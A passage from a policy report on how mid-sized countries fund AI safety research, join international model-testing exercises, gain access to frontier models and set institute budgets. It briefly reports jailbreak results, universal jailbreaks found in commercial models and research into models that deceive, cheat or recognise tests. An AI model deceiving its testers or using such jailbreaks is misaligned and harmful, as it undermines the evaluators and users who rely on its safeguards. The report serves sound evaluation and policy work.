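Canada's money stays at home. Davidson describes it as money "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research", and it went to four projects at Canadian universities. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*:

- Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, is using game theory to look for safety guarantees when several AI agents work together.
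- Linglong Kong, at the University of Alberta, is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has learned to deceive or cheat.
- Yonatan Kahn, also in Toronto, is generating artificial physics data, so that researchers know the right answer when they test what a model has learned.
- Bei Jiang, also in Alberta, is estimating the rates of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never see them.

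The four grants cost C$660,000 in the first year. Extending them all for a second year would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so C$1 million covers a second year for only two of them unless CIFAR finds more money. Each grant is C$165,000 (about £90,000), a fifth of the fund's average award, but it is 65% more than one of CIFAR's domestic Catalyst Grants and comes with computing and expert support.

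Canada in effect paid for its own researchers to go through the British review, and it is hard to say how much alignment research it gained. Canadian researchers could have applied without any Canadian contribution, and the fund might still have supported some of the four projects that CIFAR lists. The fund also gave a grant to LawZero, the Montréal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, which is not one of the four.

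Australia had joined the Alignment Project by the February 2026 announcement, but the British government didn't say how much Australia contributed or name any Australian project. Australia's AI Safety Institute doesn't mention the fund in its account of its international work. If Australia matched Canada, it paid a little over A$1 million, nearly a third of the institute's A$3.6 million budget for 2025–26. The public should be told what a contribution of that size paid for.

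### Who selects the research

The British institute wrote the research priorities and runs the competition. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out two main questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Seven outside advisers guide the fund's direction. Five work at American universities or non-profits, one is at Google DeepMind, and the seventh is Bengio.

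Applicants first send a short form, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. A researcher rejected at this stage has spent a few days applying, whereas Norwegian teams spent months on applications for AI centres. Each shortlisted team then has four weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert who helps improve the proposal. Sponsors will naturally want the proposals they worked on to win, so a panel independent of them judges the final version.

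Each funder may also score the proposals by its own criteria before the final decisions, which makes it easy for a country like Canada to reserve its money for its own researchers. The same rule applies to companies. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support. That is plausible for the first round, because OpenAI joined after the expert review. In a later round, OpenAI would be there from the start and could score proposals like any other funder.

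### The first joint test: one model, three scores

Countries can also share the work of testing models. Members of the international network of institutes have published three joint exercises, which were mainly meant to find out whether different governments get the same result from the same test.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a set of school maths problems. The American team initially measured 96.4% correct answers and the Singaporean team 89.9%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the teams swapped code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how the software picked the answer out of the model's text and how long the model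 could reason before being cut off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The model scored 73.3 out of 100 on a reading test in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. No bug could explain the gap, but the American testers had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. All three scores are valid, but the British one shows what the model does with little help, while the American one shows what it can do with more. A minister comparing two countries' reports on a dangerous ability would need to know how much help the model had in each.

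### The second test: ten languages

Singapore led the next exercise, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The group tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Native speakers checked the translations and judged the answers. Some countries borrowed staff for the work. Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

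*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest point. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, however, English scored below the best of the other languages.

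The exercise also tested whether another AI model could replace the human judges. The model disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common disagreement, the model accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. This result is useful to small institutes considering an AI judge to save money on annotators.

Local law made the languages harder to compare. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but its copyright there had expired in 2016. Most of the results also come from a single run per language.

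### The third test: agents

The same nine participants then tested AI agents in two parts. Singapore led the first, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking software. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the open-weight model 23%.

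These numbers reflect incompetence as well as danger. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it and a harmless one by completing it safely or asking for clarification, so it could also fail because it was unable to do a harmless task. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. The open model kept sensitive information safer in Farsi than in English, but Canada's annotators suspected this was because it couldn't follow the attackers' instructions in Farsi. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

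Translation caused further problems because the teams had to translate software as well as text. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail and lower the agent's score. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the AI judges disagreed with humans in about 23% and 28% of cases, more often than in the language exercise.

Britain led the second part, on hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 practice tasks, usually ten times each, and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt brought almost no extra successes, and going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty. Both findings could cut a small institute's computing costs, though stronger models may make better use of a higher text limit.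 Faults in the test machines, such as missing or misnamed files, turned up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The models could still have solved those tasks another way, but the published success rates are probably too low.

The report also contradicts itself about which model got worse as the testers made its output more random. Its statistical analysis identifies "Model E", but its list of key findings identifies "Model F", and the British summary repeats the key findings. The detailed results support Model E. Because the models are anonymous, an outside laboratory can't rerun the test to check.

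In July 2026, twenty months after the pilot, the network, now known as NAAIMES, published its first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The AI Security Institute says the guidance covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and look for bugs, and that guidance on agents comes next. The institute does not announce a fourth joint test. Pairs of countries can also work together without the whole network, as South Korea and Singapore did when they tested whether office and customer-service AI agents leak data.

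### What a partner gains

Expert review is probably the most valuable thing a small country gets from a joint fund, because its own qualified reviewers are often applicants too, as in Canada. A British panel is more independent of Canadian applicants, though not completely, since Bengio advises the fund that gave LawZero a grant. His published role is to guide the fund's direction, not to choose projects.

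A partner also avoids building its own grants office, which a contribution of C$1 million would hardly justify. Canada went from announcement to awards in less than seven months, faster than many research councils manage on their own. The fund also reaches economists and mathematicians who might never notice a call for proposals from a small safety institute.

Joint testing instead gives institutes practice. Singapore's engineers found their error because two other teams had run the same test, and an institute working alone might have published the incorrect figure of 89.9%. Institutes learn much less about the newest dangers from these exercises. Six of the seven models in the main tests were open-weight, and none of the reports describes testing a model before its release, so institutes that take part still need early access to new models.

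### What a partner gives up

Britain sets the Alignment Project's priorities. They suit a country that worries about loss of control, but a government more concerned with fake evidence in court or unsafe medical chatbots would find little that addresses its concerns. Reserving money for domestic researchers doesn't solve this, because their projects still have to fit Britain's priorities.

The grants also produce little advice for the government that pays. Teams report their progress to the fund, and the British team running it reviews their final reports. Jiang's work on rare failures could be very useful to Canadian regulators, but only if somebody in Ottawa reads it and can question it. A partner could ask each project it funds for a yearly briefing, which would take the researchers a day or two. At least one technically trained official would still need to attend.

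OpenAI and Anthropic are donors here too, so their money raises the same question of independence as the credits for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Researchers may also hesitate to criticise a donor whose money they hope to win again. The risk seems modest for abstract mathematics and larger for work showing that a particular company's safety method fails. Refusing OpenAI's £5.6 million, however, would mean funding about 12 fewer projects of average size. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies donate but not score proposals, and to publish what each one gave.

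Finally, a partner depends on decisions it doesn't control. When the Alignment Project's second round failed to open, any researcher in Toronto or Sydney who had spent the spring preparing an application had nowhere to send it. To protect its researchers, a country could ask Britain to commit to two rounds before the country pays, or keep the right to spend its share through its own research council if a round doesn't open on time. Partners in joint testing also depend on others' decisions. The United States helped to run the first exercise but not the next two, and NIST, the agency that houses the American institute, says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST 2026).

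## What a country can contribute without frontier labs, large compute or early access

A government that relies on shared funds and joint tests depends on its partners' decisions, so it also needs to know what its researchers could do alone. The British institute has a frontier lab nearby, plenty of computing power and early access to models. Most mid-sized countries lack all three, but a good deal of useful research doesn't need them.

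### The three missing inputs

Only a developer has the intermediate versions saved while training its models, and only its staff see how it uses models it hasn't released. A country without a frontier lab can't study either directly. It also has to pay more to recruit people with lab experience, because they usually have to move from abroad. The lack of a lab doesn't affect a mathematician working on theory or a hospital testing a chatbot it already uses.

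A shortage of computing rules out experiments that train very large models. Suppose a government wanted to train one at the threshold of 10^26 operations that Schwab and colleagues use to identify frontier developers. A processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours. At $3 an hour, the bill would be around $208 million, more than twice the British institute's annual budget. (The speed and the price are illustrative.)

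Looking inside a finished model costs far less. Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model in the first joint test, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Running it therefore requires at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting two machines with eight processors each would cost about $35,000 for a month at the same hourly price. A university could pay that for one project but hardly for every doctoral student, so most students would have to use smaller models. Even well-funded institutes have trouble with the largest models. According to NIST, hosting arrangements limited the American and British institutes to a selection of cyber tests when they tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

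Without early access, a government can't find out what a closed model can do before its release. After release, the developer's safeguards make the model's full abilities harder to measure, but researchers can still test the safeguards. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

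### What open weights can stand in for

The British AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, based on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest require ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

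The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best model at hacking. So the upper figure of seven months applies to the best open model, and others can be further behind. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model may stall through poor planning rather than poor hacking.

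Two other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, an independent group, put the gap at 5.7 months for hacking, according to The Decoder, and the AI Security Institute cites outside data showing a gap of four to eight months for AI abilities in general. The three estimates probably draw on many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Researchers can look inside open-weight models and retrain them. These are also the right models to test if the concern is criminals who download their tools. Testers and criminals get the model on the same day, so a government that starts testing promptly isn't months behind.

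Open weights are a poor substitute when a closed model suddenly improves. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured. If the earlier gap of four to seven months held, an open model of similar ability would appear between August and November, but AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3, an open model released that summer, was still well behind the leading American models at writing exploits, although The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the result as consistent with the earlier gap. Researchers also can't use an open model to test whether a closed developer's filters and account bans work, because those safeguards are separate from the model's weights.

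For a small country, finding experts with time to build the simulated network is much harder than paying to run the tests. One attempt at the network, using up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460.

### Where $10 million over two years might help

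*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers which technical areas deserve funding. It listed 105 areas, and each expert rated the ones they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. "Importance" meant that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. "Tractability" meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, was its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

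| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
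| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

None of the five strictly requires a frontier lab. Researchers can study how abilities emerge by comparing open models of different sizes from the same developer, and they can test oversight methods on open-weight agents. Weapons tests need specialists and secure storage wherever the model comes from. However, the survey lists subsidised access to frontier models among the measures that would help.

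The order of the ranking deserves little trust. Of 515 people invited, 53 answered, and they rated about five areas each, so each area received fewer than three ratings on average. If one of the three people who gave the top area full marks for importance had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third place. The researchers also recruited many experts because they had written key papers on the listed subjects, and people tend to think their own field is important. Agent oversight, with nine ratings on each question, is the safest choice of the five.

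Eight other areas scored high for importance but low for tractability. They involve either security engineering, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, or a deep understanding of how models reason. O'Brien and colleagues think these need larger programmes lasting several years. Their two-year limit also counts against theory, since a doctoral student hired at the start would be only halfway to a degree when funding ended.

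The survey question was about spending $10 million over two years on one area. That is $5 million a year, close to the average annual budget of Australia's whole institute. A mid-sized country with a similar budget could fund perhaps one of the 105 areas at that level, so it would have to choose based on what its people are already good at.

### What small projects have found and what they cost

Theory is the cheapest place to start. Bei Jiang's project at the University of Alberta, which studies failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch, receives C$165,000 for one year. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day for a service that answers a million questions a day. A method that estimated the rate from near-failures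 would save a great deal of computing. The grant dates from early 2026, so it's too soon to judge the method, and many theoretical projects end without a usable result.

Tests in local languages give quicker results. In Simula's tests of August 2026, the largest models adapted to Norwegian resisted false claims less well than the originals. A foreign lab would have had little reason to look for this. Simula hasn't published the cost. If three people worked on the tests for six months, they would have cost about NOK 2.6 million, or $260,000, based on the institute's average of NOK 1.7 million per employee a year.

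Protecting national infrastructure can cost far more, though much of that money would be worth spending anyway. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. About 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. CPO Magazine reports that participants share $100 million in credits, so the model use cost at most $10,000 per flaw, excluding the cost of checking and repairing it.

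A country without early access to frontier models could test how well open-weight models attack a copy of its own power or water network. Most of the cost would be the engineers who build the copy. The British institute's simulated networks don't yet include active defenders, so a team that added them would also be doing new research. Few foreign institutes are likely to model another country's infrastructure, such as the Dutch flood barriers, even if the results would interest them.

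A country can study AI incidents without frontier models or large compute. Schwab and colleagues report that the public AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could come from better reporting as well as from more harm. They also studied twenty jurisdictions and found that incident rules generally don't require anyone to report near misses or provide a way to combine related incidents that are too small to report separately. Five people wrote the study as part of a summer programme. Employing five people full-time for three months would cost about €226,000 at the German rate of €181,000 per post a year. Collecting incident reports costs more and works best with a legal duty to report, like the one Australia has planned.

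Better evaluation methods can change how governments interpret results they already have. Lyptus Research measured a model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, reached 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. As in the first joint test, both figures are valid, so a shared standard should require testers to state the token limit.

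Lyptus put all its data online. Its study used 291 tasks, and a full run at ten million tokens per task would cost about $2,500 at the price the British institute paid for Claude Opus. The Japanese institute's corrected test of GLM-5.3 cost $679. The skilled labour behind each test must have cost many times more than the model fees. This kind of work probably gives a mid-sized country with a few good engineers the most influence for its money, because every institute that adopts a better method also gets better results.

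### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview

Kate Chaney argued in Australia that a larger budget would earn early access to models. Mythos Preview is the best available test of that claim because many governments wanted access to it at the same time. The British institute tested the model and published an assessment in April 2026. Germany's cybersecurity office learned how the model worked in talks with Anthropic but got no direct access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party* reports that Politico asked eight European cyber agencies about the model, and most seemed disappointed, although some had been allowed a limited preview.

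On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Japan's finance minister announced the same day that her government and some Japanese financial institutions had access (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026).

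| Government | Access to Mythos Preview in 2026 | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Its institute tested the model in April | Voluntary cooperation by Anthropic |
| Japan | The government and some financial institutions, from June | A commitment from the US Treasury; no payment by the government |
| Germany | Talks only in April; German organisations reportedly included in June | Anthropic's security requirements |
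| Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea | Organisations reportedly included in June | Anthropic's security requirements |
| European Union | Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency in June | Followed meetings between Anthropic and the European Commission |
| Norway and Singapore | Not among the 14 countries named, but the list is incomplete | Unknown |

Most of the June access was for defence. When a bank scans its own code with Mythos, its government doesn't necessarily learn whether the model deceives testers or helps people make weapons. So the table shows far more countries using the model than studying its safety. The published accounts name only one national safety institute among the recipients, Britain's.

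Events in September allow a cleaner comparison, because the British institute's access changed while its budget, staff and secure rooms stayed much the same. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, the first time it had left the British out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American officials had tested them, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said this was because "they're American companies". The administration had reversed the request by 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister said his government had worked closely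 with Washington to keep its access. Google had by then given the institute its unreleased Gemini 4 Argon (Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*).

For model access, American consent matters more than money. The best-funded institute of its kind lost access to a model at a foreign government's request and regained it through diplomacy. Japan also relied on a political relationship. Its finance minister thanked the US Treasury secretary for honouring a promise made about three weeks earlier and didn't mention Japan's safety institute. She also said the American side had probably needed difficult coordination over classified information, defence and earlier access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

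Alliance ties can't fully explain Britain's access, though. Canada and Australia also belong to the Five Eyes, yet The New York Times reported in May that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. Skill is the most likely reason. The institute had been testing frontier models for more than two years, and Microsoft's president told the BBC in October that people in technology would name Britain as the leader in this work. But Britain also had earlier promises from the companies, so it is hard to separate the effect of its skill from that of its good relations with them.

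Secure facilities seem to be required for early access. Each new Glasswing organisation had to meet Anthropic's security conditions before it could use the model. A country that fails to meet them presumably gets no access, but there is no sign that exceeding them brings more. Money helps indirectly by paying for skilled staff and secure facilities, but there is no published case of a government getting a model because it had raised its budget.

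A government can also lose access after obtaining it. In June an American export control order led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos-class models worldwide (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). Two weeks later the Commerce Department let the company give Mythos 5, a newer version, to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The head of South Korea's AI safety institute said the episode had unsettled his counterparts, and delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked Washington for earlier information next time (Yoo, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, 2026). A mid-sized country should prepare a team and a secure room in case it is offered access, and give the team work that doesn't depend on that access.

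### Leicht's case for national interests

Smaller countries may seem foolish to spend money trying to make American AI safer if Washington can stop a company from sharing a model with Britain. Anton Leicht makes a version of this argument in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He had co-written the 2025 case for a German institute, so he doesn't object to public expertise as such. He criticizes advocates who want middle powers to influence how the United States and China develop AI through domestic regulation, treaties or economic pressure.

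Leicht thinks these efforts fail because American companies can ask their government for help whenever a foreign rule becomes a burden. Quiet technical regulation might once have worked, but AI is now too prominent for ministers to leave to specialists. He also thinks the attempts do damage, because they make safety look like a foreign, European idea to Americans and use a country's limited bargaining power on a global cause, so politicians at home stop listening to the advocates.

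He wants the same people to help their own countries cope with AI. He expects criminals to target rich but poorly prepared populations, and a government that can't regulate the models will have to invest in defences. He also worries about workers whose wages become revenue for foreign companies, since their own government can't tax that revenue and redistribute it. A research budget based on his view would favour protecting infrastructure and developing defensive technology, and alignment research would have to show some benefit at home.

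Schwab and colleagues partly answer Leicht's argument. They concluded that published evidence could not yet settle it, so they mapped the rules that twenty middle powers have for general-purpose AI. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. That is more activity than Leicht's account might suggest. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to undergo evaluation. This supports his doubts about whether foreign governments can control developers, although the study ended before Australia promised to require independent evaluation. If American companies comply with the Australian law once it takes effect, Leicht's view will look too pessimistic.

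The study also describes a disagreement about whether European rules change what companies do elsewhere. One side argues that companies can sell the same model everywhere and only write more paperwork for Europe. The other side points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. If so, a rule for European users would also protect Norwegians and Koreans.

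Leicht's argument is much weaker against research than against regulation. A lab in California can voluntarily adopt a monitoring method from Edmonton, and the American public has no reason to resent that. The difficulty with funding such work is economic. A country with 1% of the world's economy might get roughly 1% of the benefit from a safer training method but would pay the whole cost of developing it. It would get the same benefit if another country paid, since most researchers publish their results. A finance minister who considered only the national interest would wait for another country to fund the research, and if every finance minister did so, nobody would fund it.

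### Expertise for using other people's research

A more selfish reason to pay for research at home is that a government needs researchers to make use of foreign results. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. For example, in talks with Germany in April, Anthropic explained how Mythos worked. How much the German government learned depended on whether its officials could ask good questions and tell a full answer from an evasive one.

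The same applies to published findings. A ministry that misread the estimate of the open-weight gap might give hospitals a year to fix their software when they have six months or less.

Reading takes fewer people than research, which is a fair argument against copying the British institute. Five good readers might be enough for most of this work, and a government could keep a few professors on call for the rest. But the readers would also need to run some tests, because that is mostly how people learn where tests go wrong. Japan's staff doubted their first score for GLM-5.3 because other testers had reported better results, but they also had to know which logs to read and which settings to change. Readers who spend part of the year on their own experiments would keep that skill, and the model fees would be small.

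Another objection is that domestic experts can't use information that foreign governments keep secret. The US government gave other institutes little warning of its June restrictions, and having more researchers in Seoul wouldn't have changed that. Expertise does help once a foreign government is willing to talk, as Fox and Leicht argued about Germany.

Nobody seems to have measured how much good this kind of expertise does. A government could begin by recording each foreign finding that changed one of its decisions, how long the change took and who spotted the finding. If the British estimate of the open-weight gap reached a health ministry within a week and led it to set its deadline for software repairs three months earlier, that would justify a good part of the salaries of the people who passed it on.

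## How to set the total: four ways to calculate a budget and a staff number

A government can set the total in four ways: copy another country, reserve a share of its AI research money, estimate the cost of the work it wants, or hire as many qualified people as it can find. Two of the most specific proposals for a national safety institute, Bitkom's €75 million a year for Germany and Takaichi's 200 staff for Japan, were based on Britain's example rather than on a list of tasks. For a hypothetical country of 10 million people with a GDP of €600 billion, the four methods give totals between about €5 million and €38 million a year.

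### What nine countries spend

The table below converts pounds at $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News's figure of $161 million for £120 million. It uses rates of about $0.70 for an Australian dollar, $0.74 for a Canadian dollar and $0.78 for a Singapore dollar, and ¥200 to the pound. The rate of ten Norwegian kroner to the dollar is an assumption. GDP and population are rounded figures for 2025.

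| Country | Institute budget and period | US$ a year | GDP and population | US$ per $1 million of GDP | US$ per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million for one financial year (reported June 2026) | 89 million | $4.0 trillion; 70 million | 22.1 | 1.27 |
| Singapore | S$50 million from October 2022, assuming five years | 7.8 million | $0.57 trillion; 6.1 million | 13.7 | 1.28 |
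| Japan | ¥8.8 billion, supplementary budget for 2025–26 | 59 million | $4.3 trillion; 123 million | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| Norway | NOK 30 million, proposed for 2027 | 3.0 million | $0.52 trillion; 5.6 million | 5.8 | 0.54 |
| Australia | A$10.5 million, 2026–27 | 7.3 million | $1.8 trillion; 28 million | 4.1 | 0.26 |
| Canada | C$50 million, 2024–25 to 2028–29 | 7.4 million | $2.3 trillion; 41.5 million | 3.2 | 0.18 |
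| South Korea | Gap: not separate from ETRI's budget | – | $1.9 trillion; 52 million | – | – |
| Germany | Gap: no long-term budget by October 2026 | – | $5.0 trillion; 84 million | – | – |
| Netherlands | Gap: no institute | – | $1.3 trillion; 18 million | – | – |

Britain and Singapore spend almost the same per person, although the British budget is eleven times as large. Relative to GDP, Britain spends about 60% more. The comparison is rough because some of Singapore's budget goes to privacy and digital identity.

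Japan's position depends almost entirely on the year. A year earlier, the institute received ¥380 million from the supplementary budget, or 60 cents per $1 million of GDP. Australia's figure includes set-up costs and falls to about $3.00 in 2027–28. Canada's could double if the extra C$50 million announced in June 2026 covers five years. Canada's figure also includes university grants, which Australia's does not. Norway's figure is a proposal and excludes safety projects in its AI research centres.

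Advocates have used comparisons like this for years. An early example, *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety* (Center for AI Policy, 2024), argued that the American institute's US$10 million was low compared with British, European, Canadian and Singaporean funding. The Center had to assume that the EU's money covered five years, because nobody had published the period. It also noted that the United States invests far more in AI than any other country with an institute, which suggests dividing safety funding by AI investment instead of GDP. Most mid-sized countries would look more generous on that measure because their AI industries are small.

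### Whether larger budgets have produced more

The best-funded institute has achieved results that no other in the table has matched. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times. But it also had early access and a head start, so these results can't be credited entirely to its budget.

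Singapore led one of the international network's joint tests and half of another with less than a tenth of Britain's funding. But counting joint tests overstates Singapore's output relative to Britain's, because the British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can't count it.

Japan comes closer to a before-and-after comparison, because its institute began publishing test results only after its supplementary funding rose 23-fold. The money probably helped, but the model fees for its best-documented test were tiny, so the useful spending was presumably on staff and the test environment. There is no evidence from these countries that doubling a budget doubles the useful findings.

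The latest international scorecard doesn't settle the question either, because it checks whether institutions exist, not how large they are. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses 24 countries on 130 yes-or-no indicators, including whether a country has a national safety institute and dedicated government funding for safety research. A fund of €100,000 therefore counts the same as a fund of €100 million. To reach the top tier for safety research, a country also needs an official method for assessing risk and a published national report, again with no minimum size.

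The scorecard covers 24 countries, excluding Norway and the Netherlands, and its data stop at 31 August 2026, the day Germany opened an institute with no long-term budget. Qiao and colleagues found that nearly half of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for safety research, but fewer than 40% had them for red teaming and related tests. They plausibly attribute the uneven progress to the need for specialist teams and sustained investment. But a minister can't use the scorecard to work out how much investment is enough, and its compilers deliberately publish no country totals or ranking.

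### What one employee costs

Estimates of the British institute's cost per employee vary widely because sources report different staff numbers. The New York Times's figure of "roughly 100" would mean £660,000 per employee. Japan's Cabinet Office counted more than 200 staff in September 2025, which gives £330,000. Bitkom's figure of more than 250, from June 2026, gives £264,000, or about €300,000.

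The last figure is the most recent and the most believable. A total of 100 is almost certainly too low, since the AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff alone.

An average of €300,000 (£264,000) per employee covers much more than pay. If pensions and employer taxes add 30%, a specialist at the normal salary ceiling of £145,000 costs about £190,000. The remainder helps to pay for computing, offices and outside research. If £5 million of the annual budget goes out as grants, excluding it lowers the average to £244,000.

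The institute also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, which are not in its budget. If it used 1% of them and they lasted five years, its share would be worth £3 million a year, or £12,000 per employee. Both corrections are much smaller than the effect of the disagreement over headcount.

The average cost per employee may also rise. HM Treasury says the institute's additional £120 million will pay for testing new systems and developing technical standards. If the money raises the budget to £106 million a year and the staff grows to 300, the cost per employee will be about £353,000. A country that copied today's €300,000 would then be using an outdated figure.

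### Matching a peer's share of GDP

The simplest method takes the last-but-one column of the table and applies it to the country's own economy:

budget = (peer's institute spending ÷ peer's GDP) × own GDP

The invented country's GDP of €600 billion is 600,000 times €1 million. At the British rate of €22.1 per €1 million of GDP, it would spend 600,000 × €22.1, or €13.3 million a year. At Canada's rate it would spend €1.9 million. The median of the six known rates is about €9.8, halfway between Norway's €5.8 and the €13.7 that Singapore and Japan share, which gives €5.9 million. At €300,000 per employee, the British rate would pay for 44 people, the median rate for 20 and the Canadian rate for six.

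A country can also match Britain's spending per person, which is about 94 pence. For 10 million people, that comes to £9.4 million, or €10.8 million. This is less than the GDP match gives because the invented country has a higher GDP per person than Britain.

A finance minister can check this calculation in five minutes, which helps in a budget negotiation. But the peer country may have had no good reason for its number. Britain announced its first £100 million in April 2023, and two months later the responsible department still had only one AI researcher, so ministers are unlikely to have based that sum on a detailed list of tests. If Germany copies Britain and a smaller country then copies Germany, the two later budgets will look like independent support for the first one.

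The answer also changes when British spending changes, even if nothing has changed at home. The extra £120 million would raise the British match for the invented country from €13.3 million to between €18 million and €21 million, depending on how many years the money covers. The cost of testing a model also does not fall in proportion to GDP. A country with a tenth of Britain's economy needs the same test of whether a model will help with anthrax, and roughly the same number of people to run it.

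### Reserving a share of AI research money

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. For a government, the formula is:

budget = reserved share × public spending on AI research

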